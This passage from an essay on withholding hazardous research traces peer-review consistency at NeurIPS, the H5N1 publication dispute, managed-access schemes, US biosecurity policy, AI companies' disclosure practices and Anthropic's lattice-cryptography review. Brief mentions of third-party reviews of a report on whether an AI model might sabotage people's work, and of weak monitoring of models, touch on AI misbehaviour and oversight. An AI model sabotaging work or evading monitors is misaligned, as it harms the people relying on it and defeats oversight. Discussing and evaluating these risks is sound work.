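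By then, rejecting the paper denies it the conference's prestige but doesn't withdraw the information. The prospect of rejection may still make some authors more careful beforehand. NeurIPS has good reasons to allow early posting, which lets researchers share work quickly and gives them a dated record of who had an idea first. A ban would remove that record and leave researchers less protected against losing credit, which the Partnership was worried about.

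Authors can also submit a rejected paper elsewhere. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, traced 680 papers that NeurIPS had rejected in 2014 to the places where they eventually appeared. NeurIPS had rejected most of them on scientific grounds, but authors can also resubmit a paper that one conference considers hazardous. The most permissive conference then decides whether the paper is published, as the most permissive country does in the formal argument against acting alone.

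The number of papers makes an earlier check difficult. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports 21,575 submissions, up from 9,467 in 2020. If reviewers flagged papers at the 2023 rate, about 690 would need an ethics review. To see hazardous work before it went online, specialists would have to look through every submission or rely on authors to alert them.

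### How often committees agree

Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence chaired NeurIPS in 2014 and tested its peer review. They picked 170 of the 1,678 submissions at random and had two independent committees judge each one. For the 166 papers that completed the process, the committees disagreed about 43, or 26%. One committee accepted 43 papers and the other 44, but only 22 papers were on both lists. With different reviewers, about half of the accepted papers would have been different.

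The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment with 882 papers, as Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) describe in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* They assigned each paper to two separate committees, whose reviewers didn't know about the duplication. The committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23%. If both had accepted papers at random at the same rate, they would have disagreed on 35%. Again, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

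Both experiments measured judgements of scientific quality, so two panels asked whether a paper was dangerous might agree more or less often.

The 2021 committees agreed least about the papers they singled out for special attention. One chose 29 of the 882 and the other chose 25, and only three papers were on both lists. Seriously hazardous papers are presumably rarer still, and reviewers have much less practice at recognising them. On 24 papers, the committees reached opposite decisions even though each was unanimous, so unanimity on one panel is weaker evidence than it seems. Sometimes one committee found a serious flaw, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed. A second panel might also catch hazards that the first missed.

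Reviewers were also poor at predicting which good papers would be influential. Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence found no significant correlation between the scores of 414 accepted papers and how often other researchers had cited them. Scores did predict citations for rejected papers. Citations roughly measure how many people take up an idea, and wide uptake is a large part of what makes a capabilities insight dangerous.

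The 2021 experiment also provides a little direct evidence about ethical judgements, because reviewers could flag papers for ethical concerns as usual. One committee flagged 23 of the 882 papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Chance alone would have produced an overlap of less than one paper on average, so the flags weren't random. Still, if one committee flagged a paper, there was only about a 13% chance that the other did too. Across the whole conference, only eight papers had flags from more than one reviewer.

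The specialists agreed more often. Among papers with two ethics reviews, both specialists found an ethical issue in about 39%, neither did in 35%, and they disagreed on the remaining 26%, as calculated from percentages that Bengio and colleagues published. If they had answered at random but found issues at the same overall rate, they would have disagreed on half. Their agreement was moderate and covered a mixture of issues, mostly unrelated to publication hazards. They also saw only papers that somebody had already flagged. They disagreed more often, on roughly 35% of papers, about whether the authors had adequately acknowledged a problem.

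Bengio and colleagues recommended clearer guidance on what counts as an ethical issue, which would probably make reviewers more consistent but not necessarily right. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that agree perfectly because both choose papers by counting the references. Reviewers would also agree if they all wrongly thought the student's shortcut was harmless.

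## Outside review of hazardous findings in the life sciences

Biologists have argued about outside review since the 1970s, long before machine-learning conferences took it up. They have applied it to findings that could conceivably help someone start a pandemic. Their best-known case is not entirely reassuring, because the same board gave opposite advice about the same research within four months.

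### From Asilomar to the journal editors

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried that altered bacteria might escape from a laboratory and make people ill. Researchers largely complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions that matched the risk, and that the most dangerous experiments should wait.

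The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, issued guidelines the following year. They still apply, though NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes replacing them with a policy covering all biological hazards.

Asilomar set a precedent for postponing risky experiments, but it had little to do with secrecy. The participants discussed accidents and left biological weapons off the agenda. The scientists who would have to follow the rules wrote most of them, which probably helped compliance but gave the public very little say.

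Secrecy became a pressing question in 2001, when the Australian mousepox paper came out and someone mailed anthrax to American politicians and journalists. In February 2003 the editors of *Science*, *Nature* and other leading journals agreed to screen papers for security risks. If the potential harm of a paper outweighed its benefits, they would ask for changes or refuse to publish it.

They have hardly ever needed to. The American Society for Microbiology was already screening papers before the agreement. Of the nearly 14,000 manuscripts its journals received in 2002, the society gave 313 a special check because they concerned listed pathogens or toxins, and sent only two to its full publications board. David Resnik and colleagues later surveyed 155 biomedical journals and found that fewer than one in ten had a written policy on dual-use research. These numbers could mean that dangerous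 papers are very rare, or that editors don't recognise them. Editors also see papers late, when the research is finished and the authors' colleagues have usually heard about it.

In 2004 the US government announced the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts. Miller's *New US board for biosecurity* described its approach as voluntary, with guidelines instead of punishments.

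### Two papers on bird flu

In the autumn of 2011 the government asked the board about two unpublished papers on H5N1, a bird flu virus. People rarely caught it, but about 60% of those with known infections died. Two NIH-funded teams had produced versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use to study how flu might spread between people. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam had submitted his paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison his to *Nature*. Before these experiments, scientists hadn't known whether H5N1 could ever spread easily between mammals.

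The government asked the board to assess how people could misuse the results, weigh the risks and benefits of communicating them, and recommend what to do. It was too late to decide whether the experiments should be done, and Fouchier had already described his at a conference in Malta that September.

On 20 December the board advised both teams to publish their general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work. It also asked them to explain the purpose of the research and their safety measures. The advice had no legal force, but the Department of Health and Human Services agreed and passed it on to the authors and editors, and the journals held the papers back. The government also promised to set up secure access to the missing details for people with a legitimate need, since health officials might use this information to watch for dangerous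 changes in wild viruses.

Twenty-two board members explained their reasons in a January 2012 article, which the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints. Their advice had been unanimous, and they called it unprecedented in the life sciences. They thought the possible harm was unusually large, perhaps a pandemic deadlier than the one in 1918. But they admitted that judging the risk meant guessing at the intentions and abilities of people who might want to cause harm, and at how well prepared the public was. Most of the 22 worked at universities and medical schools, and the others included employees of GE Healthcare, a health foundation and a biodefence institute.

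In *Should the new flu stay secret or does secrecy kill*, Zimmer quotes a critic who thought the advice had "no scientific basis". The critic argued that changes that helped the virus spread between ferrets might not help it spread between people, so the paper would enable only more experiments. The critic also said that little-known scientists often do the best experiments. This last point is a serious objection to restricted access, because the people who approve applicants will find it easiest to approve scientists they have heard of.

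### The Geneva meeting

On 20 January flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of work. Four weeks later the World Health Organization (WHO) brought together 22 experts for two days. According to CIDRAP's *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012), they agreed to extend the pause, and all but two wanted both papers published in full after a delay. The two were Paul Keim, who chaired the NSABB, and Anthony Fauci, who directed the NIH institute that had funded the studies.

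The group's reasons were partly practical. It considered the board's plan to publish shortened papers and share the rest privately, and unanimously concluded that nobody could set up such a system quickly. Someone would have had to decide which health officials and scientists around the world needed the details, and find a legal way to give them access.

WHO also had its own agreement to protect. In May 2011, after years of negotiation, its member states had adopted rules under which countries share samples of flu viruses and receive some of the benefits of the resulting research. A country that had supplied a virus might reasonably object if American officials then decided who could read the research on it.

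Peter Sandman, a risk-communication consultant, told CIDRAP that the mix of participants seemed to weight the meeting against restrictions. Fouchier and Kawaoka both took part, as did editors from *Science* and *Nature* and several other flu researchers. Sandman said that society should decide how much safety is enough, not "experts who have a horse in the race". He also mentioned WHO's interest in its virus-sharing agreement.

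Authors can explain their data better than anyone, so excluding them would have weakened the meeting in a different way. But they could have answered questions and then left the decision to others. People didn't simply follow their institutions' interests. Fauci, for example, opposed full publication of work his own institute had paid for.

### Why the board changed its mind

Fouchier and Kawaoka revised their papers after the Geneva meeting, and the NSABB met again in closed session on 29 and 30 March. This time it questioned the authors in person. It also heard from health officials, flu experts, journal editors and security specialists, received unpublished information about the virus in the wild, and had a classified briefing. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's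 after some scientific clarifications.

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) explains what had changed. In January, the board's members had written that one team's virus spread between mammals and remained highly dangerous. By March, the majority thought that neither paper described a virus with both properties, so they didn't expect the papers to help anyone cause harm in the near future. They said they would need to reconsider if the authors added information that could.

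The majority had also become more optimistic about the benefits. New evidence about wild viruses suggested that knowing the specific genetic changes could help officials track dangerous strains and choose vaccines. Kawaoka told Scientific American (*Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*) that he thought a better understanding of the public-health implications had influenced the decision. And the majority worried that other countries would accuse the United States of hiding useful health information.

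The practical options had also narrowed. The December advice had depended on a secure system that the government promised that month, but the system still didn't exist. The board called the need for one "critical". Without it, leaving out the details would have kept them from health officials as well as from terrorists.

The six dissenters disagreed with the majority about the facts. To them, Fouchier's altered virus seemed as dangerous as the natural one, and they thought his paper would be immediately useful to someone planning an attack. They also doubted that health officials would benefit soon, because wild viruses might evolve differently and the existing monitoring system couldn't detect a fast-spreading strain in time. Focusing too much on the laboratory changes might even distract officials from more important ones.

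Michael Osterholm, one of the six, complained in a letter to the NIH that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers to produce the result they got. He thought the board should have heard from more experts without a stake in the outcome. Outsiders can't easily judge this complaint, because the meeting was closed and part of the evidence was secret. But whoever chooses the speakers for an expert panel can influence the outcome without having a vote.

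The voting rule also mattered. If the board had required unanimity, it would have advised against publishing Fouchier's paper. Under a two-thirds rule, the paper would have passed with exactly the votes it needed. Experiments at NeurIPS have shown that two committees often disagree about the same paper, and here a single board reversed its own decision. The reversal isn't necessarily a fault, because the board had much better information in March, but it suggests that the first decision came too early, before anyone had questioned the authors thoroughly or found out whether restricted access was possible.

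On 20 April the director of the NIH announced that he and the health secretary accepted the new advice, according to Akst's *Publish H5N1 Papers, Says US Gov’t*. The Dutch government separately required Fouchier to get an export licence before sending his final paper abroad, which he did. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. According to the blog emptywheel, *Science* devoted a whole issue to the subject and let anyone read it without a subscription.

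The same post concluded that the board's fears had been "entirely unfounded", which nobody could have known so soon after publication. Even many years without a catastrophe wouldn't prove that, since a small risk of catastrophe usually doesn't lead to one.

### Managed access at IBBIS

Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science* in 2012, had hoped that a system for sharing sensitive details would exist before the next such case. In October 2025 the journal published a paper that used such a system. Companies that make DNA to order run software that checks for dangerous sequences. A team led by Microsoft researchers used AI to design more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins, entirely on computers, and found that the software often missed them. Developers of the software then wrote a fix, but WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* reports that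 a small fraction of the variants still got through.

The team published its main finding but gave the sensitive data and methods to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes the arrangement. IBBIS divides the material into tiers by how dangerous it is. A researcher who wants the material applies to IBBIS and states who they are, where they work and what they plan to do with it. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the application. Before receiving anything, successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise of confidentiality.

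Microsoft pays for this through an endowment, which is better than an annual payment because IBBIS doesn't risk losing next year's money by making a decision Microsoft dislikes. The arrangement also provides for releasing material once the danger has passed, and for another trusted organisation to take over if IBBIS can't continue. Conjecture's secrecy policy had no plan for the company's closure, and MIRI set no date for reviewing its withheld results.

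The Microsoft team had an easier problem than the bird flu researchers. The people who most needed its data were a fairly small group of DNA screening specialists, whereas health officials in dozens of countries might have wanted the H5N1 details. A fix was also available to install. The team planned the restrictions with IBBIS while preparing the paper, so the journal didn't have to devise a system for them after accepting it.

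Vetting can still shut out good scientists from less famous institutions. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, interviewed more than 20 experts for *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, which proposes a more general approach. It recommends matching the strictness of access to the danger of each tool, and weighing security against fair access. In practice this means deciding what makes a user legitimate and how to check it. A self-taught researcher in a country with few biosecurity experts may have no obvious way to prove good intentions, whereas a well-known professor can probably do so quickly.

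The restrictions don't cover the general fact that AI can redesign dangerous proteins so that screening software may miss them. Publishing that fact was useful because it gave companies a reason to improve their software. The doctoral student could give her training code to a similar organisation, but that would protect very little if her paper described the shortcut.

### American rules from 2012 to 2026

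The day before the NSABB announced its second decision on the bird flu papers, the US government published a policy on federally funded dual-use research. It was the first of several, each covering a different range of work.

| Policy | Research that needed special review | Main reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Certain experiments with 15 listed pathogens and toxins | Federal funding agencies |
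| 2014 | The same | Universities and other research institutions, as well as the agencies |
| 2017 | Work likely to create more dangerous versions of potential pandemic pathogens | A panel at the Department of Health and Human Services |
| 2024 | Certain experiments with a much longer list of agents, and work on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential | Researchers, institutions and agencies, with the department reviewing the riskiest work |
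| 2026 | Work with any biological agent that could have one of seven dangerous outcomes and cause serious harm to society | A committee at the institution, then a single national body |

*New Policy on Mitigating Risks of Bio Research* (Aftergood, 2012) explains that reviewers under the first of these policies could classify a risky project or end its funding. But reviewers can do little about risky projects that don't reach them. The libertarian magazine *Reason* (2025) reports that the panel set up in 2017 reviewed only a handful of experiments and allowed almost all of them. The magazine adds that the panel never vetted coronavirus experiments in Wuhan that should have come before it.

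The 2024 policy was due to take effect in May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order on biological research, and two days later NIH's *Implementation Update* withdrew the agency's instructions for following the 2024 policy. NIH also stopped accepting new proposals for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous. In June it told researchers how it would end or suspend existing projects. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute, counts 40 paused projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

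The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came on 20 July 2026. It bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and for life-science research in certain foreign countries or with certain foreign institutions. Projects that might produce one of the seven outcomes, such as a virus that spreads more easily, can go ahead only after a review.

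Once the system is running, a researcher who wants federal money for biology will have to state in writing whether her project could produce any of these outcomes. If it could, she and a committee at her institution will weigh the risks and benefits. The committee must have at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest. If an agency is considering the project, the researcher and committee will then prepare a full assessment and a plan to keep the work from becoming forbidden research. The national body should normally give the agency its recommendation within 90 days, or 30 in urgent cases.

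This body can also check up to a quarter of the statements in which researchers say their work carries no such risk. If approved work unexpectedly seems to carry that risk, the researcher must stop at once and tell the agency within 24 hours. Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose their existing grants and up to five years of federal funding for the life sciences. Even failing to recognise that a project has become dangerous can lead to this penalty. A researcher who wrongly says her work is safe therefore risks far more than one who wrongly says it might be dangerous, so many will probably ask for reviews they don't need.

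The policy leaves most publication decisions to authors and editors. A project's safety plan may require the authors to warn a journal before submitting a paper. Journals "should consider" setting up special reviews, but they don't have to. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, the health department's summary, says the government doesn't intend to impede publication. But the policy's definition of serious harm to society can include an information hazard, so a panel can oppose funding a project partly because of what others would learn from it, years before there is a paper.

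For decisions about whether to do research, the American system now resembles one of the options Miller and Selgelid listed, an independent authority above local committees. The researcher and editor still decide whether to publish it. Reviewing experiments beforehand makes more sense than relying on editors alone, since nobody has to keep a result secret if the experiment never happens. The drawback is that a panel must predict what an experiment will show.

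Scientists have mostly criticised the policy's wording. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, told Huxiu's source that it could be too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert, expects it to discourage infectious disease research in general. The American Society for Microbiology warns in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the ban will make it harder to respond to outbreaks. The society's chief strategy officer would rather spend money on safer laboratories and training.

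The system isn't fully working yet. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), flagged projects must wait until the agencies issue detailed guidance and set up the national body. The agencies had 120 days, until 17 November, to issue the guidance. A week later, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a page of regulatory news for researchers, still listed the NIH guidance as something to watch for. Some scientists have therefore waited well over a year to learn whether they can continue.

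### What AI safety could borrow

Governments can attach conditions to research grants because universities need the money. An institution that accepts federal life-science funding must check all its life-science research for these dangers, even projects funded by others. A similar rule for computer science could cover the doctoral student through her university. It wouldn't cover most of the research at large AI companies, which fund it themselves.

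Government contracts might give officials some influence over companies. Under the July policy, institutions that take no federal research money but ignore the recommended precautions may find it harder to win grants or contracts later. Many AI companies want to sell to governments, so a similar condition might matter to them. But a company could decide that a secret training method was worth more than a government contract.

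Biologists also have standing committees to review their work. American institutions that do genetic research with NIH support must have a biosafety committee, and these committees have handled laboratory risks for decades. The proposed policy in NIH (2026) would extend their work to other biological hazards and require institutions to post the committees' membership online. University AI departments have no comparable body for judging whether a finding could speed up dangerous AI. They could create one, but would have to find reviewers who understand both machine learning and how others might use the result.

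Even established reviewers need stable rules. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025) studied how biosafety staff interpreted the 2024 policy, which the government dropped almost immediately after introducing it. Staff had to prepare for one system and then start again. AI changes faster than biology, so detailed rules for AI research might be out of date even if no government withdrew them.

AI researchers would find agreed lists even harder to copy. For years, American reviewers could start by asking whether a project involved one of 15 named agents, which missed some dangers but was easy to answer. AI researchers have no accepted list of dangerous findings, and an accurate one could itself be hazardous, as Vanessa Kosoy recognised. Naming the smallpox virus reveals far less, because everyone already knows it is dangerous.

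American officials have now largely replaced lists with judgements about risk, and complaints about vague wording show how difficult those judgements are. AI reviewers would face the same difficulty without the decades of experience that biologists have with particular pathogens. The bird flu board could discuss specific viruses and experiments on ferrets, and its members still disagreed over whether one virus remained highly dangerous. Reviewers of the student's shortcut would have to guess whether it worked in large models.

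Biologists also have more than one chance to stop misuse, because someone who learns how to make a dangerous agent still needs materials, equipment and skill. By July 2027 NIH will require the researchers it funds to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow its screening rules, with a similar requirement for machines that make DNA in October. Suppliers of computing power could similarly ask customers about risky AI projects, as Google might have done with the GPT-2 copies in 2019. But this would have little effect on a company with its own data centres, and more efficient training methods reduce how much computing anyone needs to buy.

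Some of biology's procedures would transfer fairly easily to AI safety. A researcher who unexpectedly finds something dangerous could pause and tell a named reviewer within a day. This would suit the student's case, since a review of her original plan would probably have missed the shortcut. Managed access is already spreading to AI products. NTI's *Risky Business* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have trusted-user programmes for models that help with biology.

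AI reviewers could also gather evidence as the NSABB did in March 2012, when it questioned the authors and heard secret information before voting. In biology, the government could supply much of that information because intelligence agencies held it, but AI reviewers would usually have to ask AI companies for it.

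## How AI companies decide what to withhold, 2023 to 2026

Much of the safety research on the most powerful AI systems now takes place inside the companies that build them. An employee who discovers something hazardous usually needs the employer's approval to publish it, and for most findings the company decides alone. But in November 2026 Anthropic showed a set of cryptography results to outside specialists and the US government two weeks before publishing them.

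### Review inside the company

Anthropic has said that it doesn't regard any area of research as automatically safe to publish. It considers releases case by case, weighing the expected safety benefit against the risk of speeding up capabilities, and has a formal infohazard review for the difficult ones. The details of that review don't seem to be public, including who carries it out and whether one worried person can block a paper. Conjecture specified both in its written policy.

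Suppose the doctoral student had joined a large AI company instead of Conjecture. Reviewers there could answer several questions that she couldn't at university. They would know whether the company already used her cheaper way of training models, and they could have someone test it on a large model. They would therefore know more about the hazard than she did. But they would also be less impartial, because their company stood to save a third of its training costs, and its competitors would save just as much if she published.

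At Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, the reported rules had more to do with competition. Current and former researchers told the Financial Times in April 2025 that the laboratory had made publishing harder. They said "strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months, and authors often had to persuade several colleagues that publication was worthwhile. One researcher said they couldn't imagine the laboratory publishing the transformer design today. Google researchers described it openly in 2017, and nearly all large language models now use it.

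A six-month wait gives Google a head start and would also give someone time to fix a flaw. The student's shortcut has no fix, so waiting would only give Google the head start.

In December 2025 Wired reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on the economic harm AI might do, and that one of its economists had resigned, telling colleagues that the team was turning into an advocacy arm. A forecast of job losses may embarrass an AI company, but it doesn't help anyone build a weapon or a more powerful model. Conjecture's secrecy policy didn't cover this kind of information.

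### Two reasons for one secret

OpenAI delayed releasing the full GPT-2 model in 2019 because of concerns about misuse. Its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 omitted the model's size, training data and training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, was unusually frank for an AI company in separating the two reasons. He told The Verge that competition was the more important one at the time, though he expected safety to matter more later.

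Some omissions are easier to explain by commercial or legal interests than by safety. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which scores the company on what it discloses, gives it zero on explaining how it acquires training data. For two of its 2025 models, OpenAI named only broad categories, such as public internet text and material from partners. A fuller answer seems unlikely to endanger the public, but it might well help a competitor or a publisher considering a copyright lawsuit.

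Secrecy about the student's shortcut is harder to interpret, because a company might withhold it out of fear of faster AI progress or only to save money. Suppose a company has 100 findings, of which ten are hazardous and 40 are commercially valuable, including four that are both. If it withholds all 46 of these, only about one in five of the withheld findings is hazardous. An outsider who hears that the company has withheld a finding therefore learns very little about whether it is dangerous. Employees may not know the reason either, if the people who approve papers answer to managers with both concerns.

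Outsiders can learn more from what a company does with a finding after withholding it. If the company calls a training method too dangerous to publish and then uses it in its next model, the company has kept the commercial benefit and accepted part of the hazard. It could still argue that it will use the method more carefully than its competitors would. If the company reports the finding to the government or warns its competitors, commercial secrecy becomes a much less likely explanation for not publishing.

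A third party who reads the secret material can also check the company's reasons for withholding it. This partly solves the problem MIRI's donors had, and AI companies have begun to allow such reviews for one kind of document, their reports on the risks of their own models.

### What outside evaluators may publish

OpenAI has let outside organisations test early versions of its models since GPT-4, and says it lets them use their own methods. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), it listed the American and British government institutes for AI safety among its testers, along with METR and other independent organisations. METR is a non-profit that measures what AI models can do and how dangerous they might be. OpenAI added that it reported testers' findings in its own safety documents "where possible and relevant", which left OpenAI to choose which findings to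 include.

METR has published its own reports too, but its early terms were restrictive. After one early exercise, it said all the work had been under a nondisclosure agreement and it hadn't had enough access for a proper evaluation. By 2025 it could publish its own evaluation of GPT-5, with some cuts. Lucas Sato of METR listed them: details of a checklist OpenAI had filled in about its assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report to the company. Sato said none of this had affected METR's conclusions or tone. He thought it was reasonable for the company to review a public report that METR didn't intend as formal oversight.

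A list like Sato's is useful because it lets readers judge whether the missing parts could have changed the conclusion. Readers still have to trust METR, but METR would damage its own reputation by misleading them.

Anthropic has given METR more to read. METR (2025) received internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees when it reviewed a pilot version of Anthropic's report on the risks from its models. METR (2026) then read the full text of a report on whether Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. It judged the redactions on four criteria, including their general scope and whether METR agreed with Anthropic's stated reasons for them. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR had five passages that the public couldn't see, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

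METR's review of the redactions directly addresses the problem of mixed motives. If Anthropic says it removed a passage for security, someone outside the company can read the passage and publicly disagree without revealing what it says.

METR accepted stricter terms for a joint exercise in which several companies gave it access to their most capable internal models. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), it wrote a private report for each company, and the company approved which non-public information could appear in the public one. This rule keeps information private unless the company agrees to release it, whereas a redaction right lets the evaluator publish information unless the company asks to remove it, and the evaluator can tell readers about the request.

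Both large companies announced new terms in late 2026. OpenAI's four assessors are METR and three other research organisations, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

| | Anthropic and METR, October 2026 | OpenAI and four assessors, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Six METR staff have access much like an employee's | Each assessor works within an agreed scope |
| Who decides to publish | METR, and Anthropic has no veto | Each assessor |
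| What the company can do | Require narrow redactions | Redact confidential information and request a delay |

Anthropic's terms look better for the public, mainly because nearly everything an assessor learns inside a company is confidential. If OpenAI interprets "confidential" broadly, it can remove facts that are merely awkward. But "narrow" is also open to interpretation, and Anthropic offers these terms only to METR, giving its other evaluators less access and less freedom to publish. OpenAI has spread access across four organisations, which may catch errors that METR's staff would all make.

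Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. But a bank can't remove its examiners, and METR is there because Anthropic agreed to it. An evaluator who expects to lose access after a harsh report has a reason to soften it, even if the company can't veto the report.

In October 2026, METR judged Anthropic's monitoring of its models to be weaker than public evidence suggested. It based this judgement partly on material the company had left out of the public version of its risk report.

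These arrangements cover what evaluators may say about a company's models and safeguards. As far as anyone has announced, they don't give METR or the others a say in whether the company publishes its own research. If the student's employer decided to keep the monitor secret, an evaluator might learn about it and object, but could not release it.

### The lattice papers

Anthropic came closer to shared review with its cryptography results. Much of today's encryption depends on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve, if someone built one. The US standards agency NIST has therefore approved replacements, called post-quantum cryptography. Two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, depend on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. An unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude found a new way for a quantum computer to attack some of these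 problems.

*Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic sent drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November 2026. Justin Drake, an Ethereum Foundation researcher, has given the fullest public account of how the reviewers came together. According to his account in *Anthropic Delayed Lattice Papers Twice, Justin Drake Says* (Basis Desk, 2026), Giacomo Fenzi and Alessandro Chiesa, two researchers at the Swiss university EPFL, had started an effort to coordinate AI companies, NIST and academics. About 20 lattice specialists met at MIT, and Anthropic then gave reviewers a package of roughly 26 results.

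The reviewers became the Cryptography Incident Review Group, which offers advice on disclosing a break in encryption and communicating with the people it affects. Its 21 listed members serve in a personal capacity. Most work at universities, and at least five are based in Singapore, Switzerland, Germany or France.

The group's website doesn't explain how it chose them. *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) noted before the papers came out that the group also had no published rules for choosing which incidents to review and no stated authority. Steve Weis, who announced the group online, worked at Anthropic but said it was "not an Anthropic group".

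The members were well qualified to check the mathematics, but some had a stake in the answer. Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM Research, for example, helped design both of the standards under attack. The bird flu researchers at the Geneva meeting had a similar conflict of interest, but it probably matters less here, because cryptographers can earn at least as much respect by breaking a system as by defending it, and anyone could check the group's reasoning once the papers were public.

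The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) came out on 30 November, the same day as Anthropic's four papers. The group concluded that the attack was no practical threat to ML-KEM or ML-DSA. Its importance lies in how the cost grows. The standards build their lattices from structured components of size n, and for a fixed number of components the attack takes a number of steps of the form

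$$n^{O(\log n)}$$

The simplest such formula, $n^{\log_2 n}$, gives $2^{64}$ steps when n is 256 and $2^{81}$ when n is 512. An attack that takes $2^n$ steps would go from $2^{256}$ to $2^{512}$. Larger components therefore add much less protection against the new type of attack than people had believed.

The real attack needs far more computing than this simplified formula suggests. The group estimated that it would take well over $2^{1000}$ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, even against the smallest versions of the two standards. Previously known attacks would need far less computing, and they are also infeasible. The improvement also doesn't apply directly to the standards, because their stronger versions add more components while n stays at 256.

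The group expected someone to improve the attack soon, and publication makes that more likely. Publication also lets defenders find out whether the standards have a serious weakness while large quantum computers are still some way off. Nobody had a reason to withhold the other three papers, which increased confidence in unstructured lattices, a slower alternative that may be harder to attack.

Its main advice was to keep moving to post-quantum cryptography, because breaking the older systems would take far fewer quantum operations. It also recommended choosing the highest security level an application can support and combining schemes that depend on different mathematics. It asked AI companies to report what they had tried, which systems had resisted and how much effort each had taken. Companies might otherwise never publish their failed attacks, which bring them little attention.

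Three days later NIST (2026) said it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It urged organisations to switch to them faster, starting with their most critical systems.

The review was a fairly good way to reach a decision. It took two weeks, while the bird flu papers were held up for months, and the reviewers answered a precise question about the cost of an attack. Nothing public suggests that the reviewers could have stopped Anthropic from publishing.

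### Leaks and rumours

The review was less successful at keeping the work secret. Drake says Anthropic first planned to publish on 25 November, then moved the date to the 27th because of Thanksgiving, and later to the 30th. Meanwhile, people were claiming online that AI had broken RSA, a widely used encryption system that the papers didn't concern. Drake blamed accidental leaks. He thought there were too many reviewers and that they should have used encrypted messages instead of Slack, a workplace chat program.

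By Conjecture's formula, 20 people who are each 95% likely to keep a secret have a 36% chance of all keeping it. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi wrote that he had seen a "very significant" result. The result didn't have to stay secret for long, but even a hint could start rumours. Kobeissi added that it had nothing to do with RSA, but false claims about RSA circulated anyway.

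The group's own website made things worse when it appeared during the last weekend with a list of eminent cryptographers and a link to a "forthcoming statement". Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When*, points out the irony that people took a body meant to give calm advice as evidence of a catastrophe. Knodel praises the group and thinks journalists should have waited, but that is a lot to ask, especially when nobody has told them for how long. A standing group would attract less attention than one that appears during a crisis. According to Drake, the organisers want to set up a successor, ideally an independent non-profit.

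Walsh (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI encryption scare was a PR stunt. It didn’t break anything*, accuses Anthropic of encouraging the panic for publicity and complains that security staff wasted time investigating it. Staff did lose that time, but the evidence for a deliberate stunt is thin, since much of the rumour seems to have come from outside reviewers and the papers themselves said that the attack had no practical consequences. OpenAI had faced the same suspicion over GPT-2.

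### When the government joined the decision

That same week, on 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other American cybersecurity offices said publicly that AI companies had told them about weaknesses in some cryptography now in use. Nobody has published these discoveries. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quotes the offices' assurance that the weaknesses did not present "an immediate and widespread threat".

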